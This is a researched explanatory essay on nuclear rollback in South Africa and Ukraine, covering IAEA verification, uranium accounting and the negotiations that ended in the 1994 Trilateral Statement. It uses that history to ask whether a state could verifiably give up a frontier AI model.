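# Nuclear rollback in South Africa, Ukraine and Libya, and whether a state could give up frontier AI

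## What does it take for a state to give up a weapon it already has?

Nuclear rollback is when a state gives up its nuclear weapons or its programme to make them. States have abandoned unfinished programmes fairly often but have hardly ever given up finished weapons. Sverre Lodgaard, in *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2011), lists 36 states that at some point worked towards a bomb. Twenty-three of them tried and stopped, nine became nuclear-armed, and four had weapons on their territory and gave them up: South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

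South Africa secretly designed and built six bombs and then dismantled them. It is the only state to have given up an arsenal it made itself. Ukraine inherited an estimated 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, the last of them went to Russia in 1996, in exchange for economic aid and political promises about Ukraine's security. Libya never had a bomb. In December 2003 it renounced an unfinished weapons programme that used equipment and design papers from a smuggling network.

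Like Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan started with Soviet warheads on their soil. Under the Minsk Agreement of December 1991, Russia took charge of the weapons, while the three host governments kept a right to veto their use. All three signed the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, which called for the warheads to go back to Russia, and Belarus and Kazakhstan later received security memorandums parallel to Ukraine's. The return was complete by the mid-1990s, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. The two cases are weak evidence about what it takes for a state to give up a weapon because, as Lodgaard points out, the warheads had stayed under Russian control all along.

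Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises a similar problem. If governments came to regard such a model as too dangerous for a rival to hold, could the rival give it up and convince the others that it had? The nuclear record is the obvious place to look for an answer, although what South Africa, Ukraine and Libya gave up was very different from an AI model.

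### Rollback, abstention, caps and freezes

Lodgaard takes his definition of rollback from Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, an article on why so few states ended up with the bomb. Levite defines it as a government's decision "to slow or stop altogether" an official weapons programme, so even a slowdown counts. A narrower definition, in which the state gives something up, is more useful for the question of surrender.

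Rollback differs from abstention, in which a state never starts a weapons program and so has nothing to give up. It also differs from a cap, under which the parties keep their weapons but agree to limit the number. The American and Soviet SALT I agreement of 1972 was a five-year cap, and its distant successor, New START, was a cap set to expire in 2026. A freeze stops further work but leaves existing weapons in place. India came close to a unilateral freeze when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and then did not test again until 1998.

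A state can also roll back and still hedge, by which Lodgaard means keeping the ability to produce weapons within a few weeks to a few years. His main example is Japan, which has never built a bomb but has large stocks of fissile material and the expertise to use them. A former nuclear power with the same assets could rearm quickly.

### Three tests

Other states can rely on a rollback only if the holder wants to give up the weapon, they can check that it has done so, and getting the weapon back would take long enough for them to respond.

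A state that already has a weapons programme is less willing to forgo the weapon than one that never began. The Carnegie Endowment's *Abating Demand* attributes this to the agencies, careers and political loyalties that the effort to build a weapon creates, which outlast the original motive. Fear of Nazi Germany drove the American bomb project in 1942, yet the United States did not close it when Germany fell. Removing the threat that started a programme may therefore not end it. A state's willingness also depends on what the other side offers and whether it will keep its word once the weapon is gone.

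United Nations inspectors eliminated Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War without much regard to what Saddam Hussein wanted, which makes Iraq look like a counterexample. But Iraq had just lost a war, a Security Council ceasefire resolution required it to disarm, and foreign aircraft controlled part of its airspace. Lodgaard calls this background "very special", and it seems hard to reproduce against a major power.

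Iraq's nuclear programme was gone by 2003, but the United States and Britain still invaded that year, believing that Iraq had kept or revived forbidden weapons. A state that disarms without convincing others gives up its weapons and may get none of the benefit. But inspections can also make a state less secure. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of why some arms agreements last, discusses a dilemma identified by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman: an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Even an honest state may refuse inspection for that reason alone.

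Checking that a state has disarmed is different from making it slow to rearm, though diplomats often confuse the two. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the Swiss government, stresses this distinction. Monitoring can deter a state from rearming by making discovery likely, but it cannot physically prevent rearmament. The physical barrier is the cost and difficulty of rebuilding, which the study treats as a scale. At the low end, a state has taken its warheads apart but kept all the pieces. At the high end, it has also disposed of its weapons-usable material and closed or converted the plants that made it. Even that state could start again, so the study suggests speaking of "unarmed" rather than "disarmed" states.

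Other states can accept reversible disarmament if they would have enough time to respond to rearmament. The New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and that truly irreversible disarmament is impossible. It is right about the impossibility, but this is an objection only to demanding permanence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, agrees that a state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and expense, would probably succeed. Analysts call the time between a decision to rearm and a usable weapon the breakout time. The time other governments have to respond is the breakout time minus however long they take to notice. If rebuilding takes a year and inspectors catch it in the second month, ten months remain for sanctions, threats or force. Even immediate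 detection would leave little time to act if rebuilding took only a week.

Treaty law adds almost nothing to the time a state needs to rearm. Nearly all arms agreements let a party leave when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea invoked the clause in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The delay has to come from how hard the weapon is to make.

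### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a design, workshops that can shape and assemble the parts, and people who know how to do the work. Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and in practice it is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the usable isotope. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Because the two are chemically almost identical, a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Uranium counts as highly enriched once the share of uranium-235 reaches 20 per cent, though bomb-makers prefer a much higher share. Plutonium comes from uranium that has spent time in a reactor, and extracting it takes a heavily shielded chemical plant. Both routes require large,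 expensive industrial plants that satellites can photograph, and dust from these plants carries traces of the work done inside.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished metal parts for a weapon. It would need one to three weeks if it started from pure oxides and similar compounds, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

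These estimates assume that everything but the nuclear material is ready: the factories exist, the technicians have rehearsed with substitute metals, and the non-nuclear components have been built and tested. The difference between a week and a year then depends only on the form of the material. A state with no material and no plant to make it would first have to obtain the material, which would take much longer.

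Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the thresholds as the minimum for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower figure would require roughly twice as many inspections, which the agency could hardly afford. The amount of material in a bomb also depends on its design. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that each South African device, which had a simple design that uses uranium inefficiently, contained 50 to 60 kilograms of HEU.

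Knowledge matters too, though it is harder to count. Libya had both centrifuges and weapon-design documents, but Hart and Kile judge in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that these brought it little closer to a bomb, because its scientists and industry could not use them. Ritchie similarly argues that an established nuclear power's weapons complex survives only while someone funds it, trains recruits and maintains the machinery, and that unwritten practical skills begin to disappear when it is neglected. This gives some support to the hope that disarmament can become harder to reverse over time. However, the documents remain, and inspectors cannot verify that engineers have forgotten what they knew.

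### What inspectors can establish

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts, measurements and inspections.

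In a 2024 brochure, the IAEA compares the core of this work to a bank audit. A state reports what material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the report with the plant's books, then check that the material is there. They count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. In 2023 the agency carried out 3,136 field verifications and had about 26,000 seals in place.

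An audit of this kind tests whether a state's declaration is correct. It is much harder to establish that the declaration is complete, with nothing left out. For two decades the IAEA concentrated on declared material, and its methods worked well for that. Then in 1991 inspectors discovered a clandestine weapons effort in Iraq, part of which Iraq had hidden inside its declared programme, and trouble over North Korea's declarations soon followed. The IAEA began an overhaul in 1993. According to a US Department of Energy (2021) history of safeguards, the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify completeness as well as correctness. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that opens more sites and records to inspectors and lets them take environmental samples beyond declared locations.

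For a state without the Additional Protocol, a clean annual finding from the IAEA means that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, while for a state with the protocol, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material did. The IAEA concedes in its glossary that even the stronger finding cannot give absolute assurance. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, nobody can deal effectively with the completeness problem, which is whether a state has declared all its nuclear material, without a high level of cooperation from that state.

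Another limit, according to Lodgaard, is that the Additional Protocol confines the agency to fissile material and related activities, so a state could work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb out of the inspectors' sight. Inspectors can tolerate this gap and leave design information alone as long as they keep track of the fissile material, because a bomb can't explode without it.

### What a frontier AI model consists of

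A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the results. Inference is the use of the finished model for tasks such as answering a question or writing a program, and it does not change the weights.

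Both processes run on AI chips, specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The amount of calculation they supply is called compute. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running one copy takes far fewer, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once also takes a great many.

The weights are a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be copied over a fast connection in minutes. The copy works as well as the original, emits no radiation and leaves no dust. Chips have to be manufactured, and the number needed for frontier training fills large buildings and uses as much electricity as a town.

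## How did South Africa dismantle its bombs, and how did inspectors check?

South Africa took its bombs apart in secret, joined the NPT, and waited twenty months before admitting that the bombs had existed. Inspectors never saw a working bomb, so they had to use old records, leftover parts and stored uranium to judge what the country had made and whether it had declared everything.

### Six bombs and part of a seventh

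The programme grew out of civil research. South Africa mines a lot of uranium, and in 1970 its government announced that local scientists had found a new way to enrich it. A year later a minister approved research into nuclear explosives for mining and construction, an idea the United States had also explored. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA's report on the later inspections, dates the shift to weapons to 1974, when the prime minister approved a limited deterrent. But according to Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the aim officially stayed peaceful until about 1977.

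The government meant to use the bomb mainly to get Western help. The strategy it adopted in April 1978 had three stages. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps others. If that brought no intervention, it would consider announcing the weapon or testing one underground. Stumpf says the strategy never went past the first stage.

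A pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, known as the Y Plant, supplied the HEU. It produced its first HEU in January 1978, and the AEC completed the first nuclear device in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over production. All the devices were gun-type, which means they fired one piece of HEU into another to cause a nuclear explosion. In 1985 the government capped the arsenal at seven. By November 1989 Armscor had finished five bombs, in addition to the AEC's first device, and had the HEU core and some other parts for a seventh. David Albright estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) that the seven cores held 385 kilograms of HEU, or 55 kilograms each.

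### Dismantling in secret

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how to get rid of the bombs and join the NPT. He approved their plan in principle that November. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990, and on 26 February de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle the weapons, melt down the HEU and return it to the AEC.

Stumpf chaired the committee that ran the work. After months of work on safety and security procedures, the teams started on the first bomb in July 1990. They removed the HEU, melted it and recast it as plain metal. They cut up or melted sensitive mechanical parts and detonated the explosive parts. De Klerk also appointed a retired academic to audit the process, but he answered to the government, not to an outside body.

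South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. It had dismantled its bombs by then, but the last of the HEU did not return to the AEC until the night of 5 September. Eleven days later South Africa signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and on 30 October it sent the agency its first inventory of nuclear material. The inventory included a large, previously undeclared stock of HEU. Robert Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that foreign observers correctly guessed where it had come from. But the treaty did not oblige South Africa to explain the stock, because a new member has to declare the material it has but not its past use.

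The government kept the bombs secret until 1993 because it feared that disclosing them earlier would bring confrontational inspections like those then going on in Iraq. It also worried about the effect on the country's tense politics. On 17 March 1993, De Klerk ordered the destruction of most of the programme's papers, about 12,000 documents according to South African History Online. Officials finished on 23 March. The next day he told Parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to inspect the sites.

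### Why South Africa disarmed

Stumpf says South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat disappeared. South Africa had feared a Soviet-backed attack, and at the peak Cuba had 50,000 troops in neighbouring Angola. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw them, and South Africa agreed to accept the independence of Namibia, the territory between the two. A bomb meant to bring Western help against Soviet allies then had little purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also cites the dissolution of the Soviet Union, but that came two years after de Klerk made the decision, so it can't have caused it. However, the Soviet retreat from eastern Europe was already obvious in late 1989.

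Isolation is harder to assess because it seems to have encouraged South Africa first to build the bomb and later to give it up. In the 1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, and the IAEA's members removed the country from the agency's board. Stumpf argues that this treatment strengthened the case for a bomb and lost Washington what little influence it had. He also says the government saw no point in joining the NPT under apartheid, since other countries would have kept shunning it anyway. Once de Klerk began political reform, membership could help end the isolation. On this account, sanctions gave South Africa a reason to disarm only after its domestic politics had changed.

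Another common explanation is that the white minority government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bomb. De Klerk gave his written order two weeks after Nelson Mandela left prison, and the government destroyed the documents thirteen months before the first democratic election, but these dates fit the other explanations just as well. The government also left its successor several hundred kilograms of HEU, the hardest part of a bomb to make. If its main aim had been to keep the bomb from the next government, it would probably have shipped the HEU abroad. The fear may better explain why the government rushed to destroy the documents than why it decided to disarm.

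No outside power paid South Africa to disarm, although the United States, and later Britain and the Soviet Union, had talked to it on and off during the 1980s about joining the NPT. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) calls the rollback unilateral and voluntary, and Kelley likewise says that South Africa acted in its own interest and not under coercion. South Africa did expect to gain wider acceptance abroad, especially in Africa. But it had decided that the bombs were a liability before anyone offered it anything in return for them, which made this an unusually easy case for diplomats.

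### Reconstructing fifteen years of production

In September 1991, four days after South Africa signed its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. Inspectors arrived in November. *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, by three agency officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), explains that the nuclear industry was so large that the task took a great deal of effort and depended on South African help to get access to disused plants and old operating records.

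Checking that the inventory was correct was fairly routine. To check that it was complete, inspectors had to find out how much HEU the Y Plant had ever made, and the plant had already shut down.

South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors decided these were not enough and also asked for its accounts and electricity consumption, along with records from a second, larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power stations. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but luckily many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had kept them only as long as required, the inspectors would have had far less to work with.

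According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team checked a random selection of the records for overall consistency, then looked closely at periods when the plant's output had gone up or down. It compared production figures with the logs of which parts of the plant were running and, from 1980 onwards, with how much power they drew. A plant that had secretly run during a supposed shutdown would have used electricity. The team also traced the HEU from the plant into reactor fuel and other products, and took many samples of the remaining uranium for analysis.

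South Africa let inspectors visit every place they asked to see, including closed laboratories, a waste store and two sites that outsiders had found suspicious. One was Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where South Africa had sunk two deep shafts in the 1970s for an underground nuclear test. It abandoned the site in 1977 after the Soviet Union and Western governments learned of the preparations. The inspectors found a corrugated metal shed there, which their hosts described as a store and workshop. They took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear tests at the site.

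They were correct, because South Africa had never tested a bomb there. But Stumpf later disclosed that South Africa had built a corrugated-iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987. This was probably the building the inspectors visited. An inspector could stand on top of a test shaft with full permission and leave without knowing it was there. The uranium records were harder to explain away.

### The uranium balance

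Enrichment does not create uranium. It splits natural uranium into a small amount of product, with a larger share of uranium-235, and a large amount of waste, with a smaller share. This waste is called depleted uranium, or tails. If F, P and W are the weights of the feed, product and waste, then

F = P + W

The uranium-235 must balance separately. If x stands for its share in each stream, then

x<sub>F</sub>F = x<sub>P</sub>P + x<sub>W</sub>W

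Combining the two equations gives the feed needed for a given amount of product:

F = P × (x<sub>P</sub> − x<sub>W</sub>) / (x<sub>F</sub> − x<sub>W</sub>)

Suppose a plant makes one 55-kilogram bomb core at 90 per cent uranium-235, starting from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent and leaving waste at 0.3 per cent. It needs 55 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 12,000 kilograms, of natural uranium.

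| Illustrative bomb core | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 12,004 | 0.711% | 85.3 |
| Product | 55 | 90% | 49.5 |
| Waste | 11,949 | 0.3% | 35.8 |

Making a core small enough to carry in a car therefore produces nearly 12 tonnes of waste. To hide the core from an inspector who can see the records, a state would also have to hide the feed and the waste, or falsify their weights and measurements so that the remaining figures still balanced.

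The Y Plant was less efficient than the plant in this example. Its waste averaged about 0.456 per cent uranium-235, so by the same formula each core would have needed more than 19 tonnes of feed. The waste would have held about 88 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 49.5 kilograms in the bomb. This was a serious problem for the inspectors because the AEC had measured its waste badly, although it had measured its HEU carefully.

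### The discrepancy

In September 1992 the IAEA reported that the team's first attempt at a balance showed an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 at both enrichment plants, but did not give its size. The agency suggested that the accounting might be the cause. The AEC had regarded depleted uranium as nearly worthless and had never set up a proper system for measuring it.

In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994), Thomas Cochran, a researcher at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked out how much this mattered. He put the Y Plant's waste at about 371 tonnes. The AEC had stored it in hundreds of cylinders, filled in layers as the plant ran. The share of uranium-235 had varied from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent over the years, so a sample from one layer might not match the rest of the cylinder. The AEC gave the average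 as 0.456 per cent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points.

A standard error of 0.071 per cent on 371 tonnes is 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Statisticians usually allow for twice the standard error in either direction, which here is 526 kilograms, or the contents of about ten bombs. Cochran estimated that all the plant's HEU contained only 758 kilograms of uranium-235. The balance alone therefore could not have shown whether South Africa had hidden enough HEU for a bomb, or even for several.

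The AEC said publicly in July 1993 that this margin of error was more than five times the actual gap. From this, Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing, enough for about two bombs. The lower figure is less certain because it assumes that the AEC would have said "six times" if it could. South Africa maintained that the missing uranium was in the waste. Cochran replied that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap as close it, and urged the United States to accept South Africa's offer to measure the waste again.

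Besides examining the waste, the IAEA went back through the Y Plant's records for particular periods of operation and shutdown, which explained much of the discrepancy. It also assessed how much HEU the plant could have made. The plant's many problems had limited that amount. In August 1979, for example, a runaway chemical reaction in the process gas shut the plant down, and it produced no more HEU for almost two years. The inspectors examined thousands of operating records, as well as technical reports on how much uranium the plant lost through chemical reactions with its own gas and metal. In September 1993 the agency concluded that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

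This was good evidence, because an estimate of the plant's capacity does not depend on the badly measured waste. It does depend on the records being genuine, but a forger would have had to make fifteen years of production logs, equipment records and transfer accounts agree with one another, with a decade of electricity figures, and with the uranium the inspectors sampled. The IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent, given the normal uncertainties in old records, but did not say how many kilograms remained unexplained. Cochran's estimate doesn't settle the amount either, since it rests on what the AEC said two months before the IAEA reported.

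South Africa said in 1991 that the plant had made about 921 kilograms of HEU. Albright's total, which includes later finds and corrections, is about 993. The extra 72 kilograms came from scrap, filters, powders and revised estimates, and contained about 30 kilograms of uranium-235. That is slightly more than the IAEA's "significant quantity", though much of the material was in forms that would be hard to use. Inspectors also spent years measuring traces of HEU in thousands of waste drums. According to Kelley, some of that work lasted until 2012, but the agency saw it as an accounting problem, not a sign of a hidden programme. Nothing found since 1991 suggests that South Africa held back a bomb.

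### Checking what was left of the weapons

After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors had to investigate the weapons programme as well as account for the uranium. Two of them happened to be at the AEC on the day he spoke, and they visited the main weapons buildings the next morning. Larger visits followed in April, June and August 1993. The IAEA's regular staff included people who could account for uranium but no bomb designers. Kelley, an American weapons engineer then employed by the agency, investigated the weapons side in about 30 working days in the field, while his colleagues spent hundreds of days on the uranium.

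The most important check was again on the HEU. Armscor and the AEC had each kept records of what passed between them, and the inspectors compared the two sets. They concluded that all the HEU that had gone into the weapons programme had come back and was under safeguards.

The evidence for the other parts was thinner. Armscor still had logbooks recording how it had built each finished bomb, and brief handwritten lists of the parts it had dismantled. Inspectors found that these matched the identification numbers on the surviving pieces. But nobody had kept a record of dismantling the parts of the first device or the experimental models. The weapons workshops also had no record of how much natural and depleted uranium they had received, because staff had treated it as ordinary metal. The inspectors filled some of the gaps by interviewing senior people from the programme and touring its old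 sites, including a disused coal mine that had once stored a bomb.

South Africa had barred inspectors from asking which foreigners had supplied the programme, since those people might be prosecuted for breaking sanctions, and from examining the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says they did not prevent a conclusion. At Vastrap in July 1993, inspectors watched workers block the two test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. The agency had agreed to count the shafts as useless once reopening them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

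Documents that would help an inspector confirm the history of a bomb may also help someone build one. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have had time to study it. Yet in 1993 the IAEA itself recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining photographs and drawings that revealed the bomb's design, and its remaining archive records after a further three months. The agency later lost its own files on the daily inspection work, which made the gap in the historical record worse. Kelley reports that when some of those files resurfaced in 2008, the agency shredded them.

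Inspectors could not confirm that every copy of the bomb drawings had been destroyed, and South African engineers later supplied Libya's nuclear program. The IAEA could accept this uncertainty because it knew where the highly enriched uranium was.

South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002, and the IAEA ended its special monitoring of the old weapons sites and equipment in 2004. In 2010 the agency concluded for the first time that *all* of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. This took almost twenty years from the first inspection, even though South Africa had wanted the inspectors to succeed.

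### The HEU that South Africa kept

South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its dismantled bombs. The NPT allows a member to hold such uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and South Africa used much of its stock to fuel the Safari-1 research reactor and to make medical isotopes. Albright estimates that 700 to 750 kilograms were left at the end of 2014. Most of this had already been used in the reactor, but 220 to 250 kilograms were unused and enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, enough for about four bombs of the old design.

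The exact figure is not public. Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024) reported that the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed the stockpile still existed but said its enrichment level was classified. The HEU is at Necsa, the state company that succeeded the AEC, according to an official reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows South African politics. Albright and others have urged South Africa to dilute the HEU or send it to the United States, but it has done neither. Monitoring equipment connects the store to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna around the clock, and inspectors visit with and without notice.

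South Africa may also start enriching uranium again. Its last enrichment plant from the apartheid period closed in 1995 because it could not compete on price. *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in October that Necsa and a subsidiary of the American company ASP Isotopes plan to build a commercial plant at Pelindaba that would make reactor fuel enriched to just below the threshold for HEU.

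## Why did Ukraine give up the warheads on its soil, and what did it get?

Unlike South Africa's bombs, the warheads in Ukraine had been catalogued by another government and were still under its command. Ukraine exchanged them for reactor fuel, American money and written promises about its borders. The fuel and money arrived, but Russia broke its promises in 2014 and again in 2022.

### The inheritance

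When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had more strategic warheads on its territory than Britain, France and China combined. Strategic weapons are meant to strike a distant enemy's homeland. The figures below are from Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history by an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations.

| Weapon | Number | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SS-24 intercontinental missiles | 46 | 460 |
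| SS-19 intercontinental missiles | 130 | 780 |
| Tu-160 and Tu-95 bombers | 44 | about 670, on cruise missiles |

That makes 176 missiles and about 1,900 warheads. Ukraine also had at least 2,500 tactical warheads, which are made for weapons used on or near a battlefield, such as short-range missiles, torpedoes and mines.

The tactical weapons left first. In December 1991 Ukraine agreed to send them all to Russia by the following July. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the shipments in March because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons. The shipments resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. On a visit to Washington in May, Kravchuk told reporters that about half the weapons had gone. The next day he said that all of them had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet, which both countries claimed.

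Kravchuk may have been genuinely confused. The historian Mariana Budjeryn writes in *Inheriting the Bomb* that the defence ministry resumed the shipments without the consent of Ukraine's civilian leaders. Polina Sinovets adds that the ministry was then under heavy Russian influence, in her review of the book for the forum *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025).

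### Custody without control

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, passed the launch codes for the strategic weapons to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, on 25 December 1991. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, some preplanned launch codes stayed in underground command centres in Ukraine, but the authority to launch remained in Moscow.

The Minsk Agreement gave Ukraine a veto over launches, but it is unclear whether Kravchuk could have used it. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile would fly unless he also gave the order. In Budjeryn's account, he had a telephone line for consultation but no link to the launch system. He asked specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not make one work. His veto therefore depended on whether the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine would call him after receiving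 an order from Moscow.

Ukraine's physical hold on the warheads was firmer. Until Ukrainian officials corrected them in the autumn of 1993, American officials assumed that Russian troops guarded the storage bunkers. In fact, Ukrainian forces guarded the bunkers and manned the launch posts. Pifer writes that Russian officials confirmed this and seemed unworried, since their officers had served beside the Ukrainians and trusted them. The Russians had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads. Budjeryn, however, writes that a Russian directorate controlled the bunkers. Pifer checked his version with retired Russian officers but says he can't fully explain the difference.

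On either account, Ukraine held strategic weapons that it could not fire, much as a state might hold an encrypted copy of a model's weights without the key. It may have been able to use the tactical weapons. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian parliament's commission on the disarmament treaties, told The Ukrainian Week (*Yuriy Kostenko*, 2024) that Kyiv could have ordered their use. Sinovets thinks they probably lacked electronic locks, or at least that Russia could not be sure they had them. If Kostenko is right, Ukraine gave up its only usable nuclear weapons before the serious bargaining began.

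### Could Ukraine have taken control?

Shortly after independence, senior missile officers spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials discussing what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine would have needed its own launch system. The warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests to show whether ageing warheads still worked. It also had no source of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a nuclear explosion and has to be replaced as it decays.

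The group expected the force to cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Kostenko recalls that the whole state budget was then about $10 billion a year. The government never published these findings, perhaps because they would have weakened its bargaining position.

Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn are more confident about Ukraine's abilities. In the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (2020), they write that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme "in a relatively short time", though they don't say how many months or years. American officials in 1993 also thought Ukraine might gain the ability to launch the missiles by itself.

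These views conflict less than they seem to, because getting control of a warhead is a different task from keeping an arsenal working for decades. Ukraine had skilled engineers and one of the world's largest missile industries, so it might have gained control of the warheads, but it lacked the plants needed to maintain them over the long term. Pifer, writing for Brookings in 2014, acknowledged that Ukraine could have kept a few weapons for a time at enormous cost, with growing doubts about whether they were safe or would work. Even that possibility worried Washington and Moscow enough to give Ukraine bargaining power.

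### What Ukraine wanted

Ukraine promised to be free of nuclear weapons before it became independent. Its parliament, the Rada, adopted the policy in July 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster turned the public against anything nuclear. Independence leaders also believed that Ukraine could never be fully free of Moscow while Moscow controlled weapons on its soil, as Bivings explains in *Why Ukraine doesn't have nuclear weapons* (2023).

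After independence, Ukraine also had an economic reason to give up the warheads. By 1993 prices were rising by more than 10,000 per cent a year, and output had fallen by as much as half since 1990. Ukraine needed Western aid, and keeping the warheads would have put that aid at risk.

Many Ukrainians still didn't want to give the weapons away for nothing, particularly while Russian politicians were claiming Crimea. The government wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads and promises about Ukraine's security. It also wanted help paying to destroy missiles and silos, and a say in how and where this was done.

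### From Lisbon to Budapest

The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 committed Ukraine to giving up the weapons but did not set the terms. It made Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia parties to START I, a 1991 treaty that cut the American and Soviet strategic arsenals. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter, President Kravchuk pledged to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within the seven years that START I allowed for reductions.

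Russia then refused to let START I take effect until all three had joined the NPT. This put pressure on Ukraine, but it also let Ukraine hold up a treaty that Washington badly wanted. Deputies in the Rada argued that Ukraine owned the weapons as a successor to the Soviet Union. Russia rejected this claim because the NPT had no category for a state that owned nuclear weapons temporarily.

Kravchuk and Yeltsin seemed to reach a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993. Russia would take all the warheads within two years of the Rada ratifying START I, and would compensate Ukraine for their uranium with reactor fuel. In a parallel agreement, Ukraine would sell Russia its share of the Black Sea Fleet in return for relief on $2.5 billion of energy debt. The agreements collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics at home said he had given away too much, and Russia accused Ukraine of altering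 the text so that it no longer covered *all* the warheads, after one of Kravchuk's advisers reportedly crossed out the word.

That November the Rada ratified START I with so many conditions that the United States and Russia refused to accept the ratification. Under one condition, Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. But the Rada had also set out what Ukraine wanted in return for eliminating the rest.

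The United States had left most of the bargaining to Russia and Ukraine. After Massandra it became a full participant, and on 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia in return for compensation, American help with dismantling and, once it had joined the NPT, security assurances.

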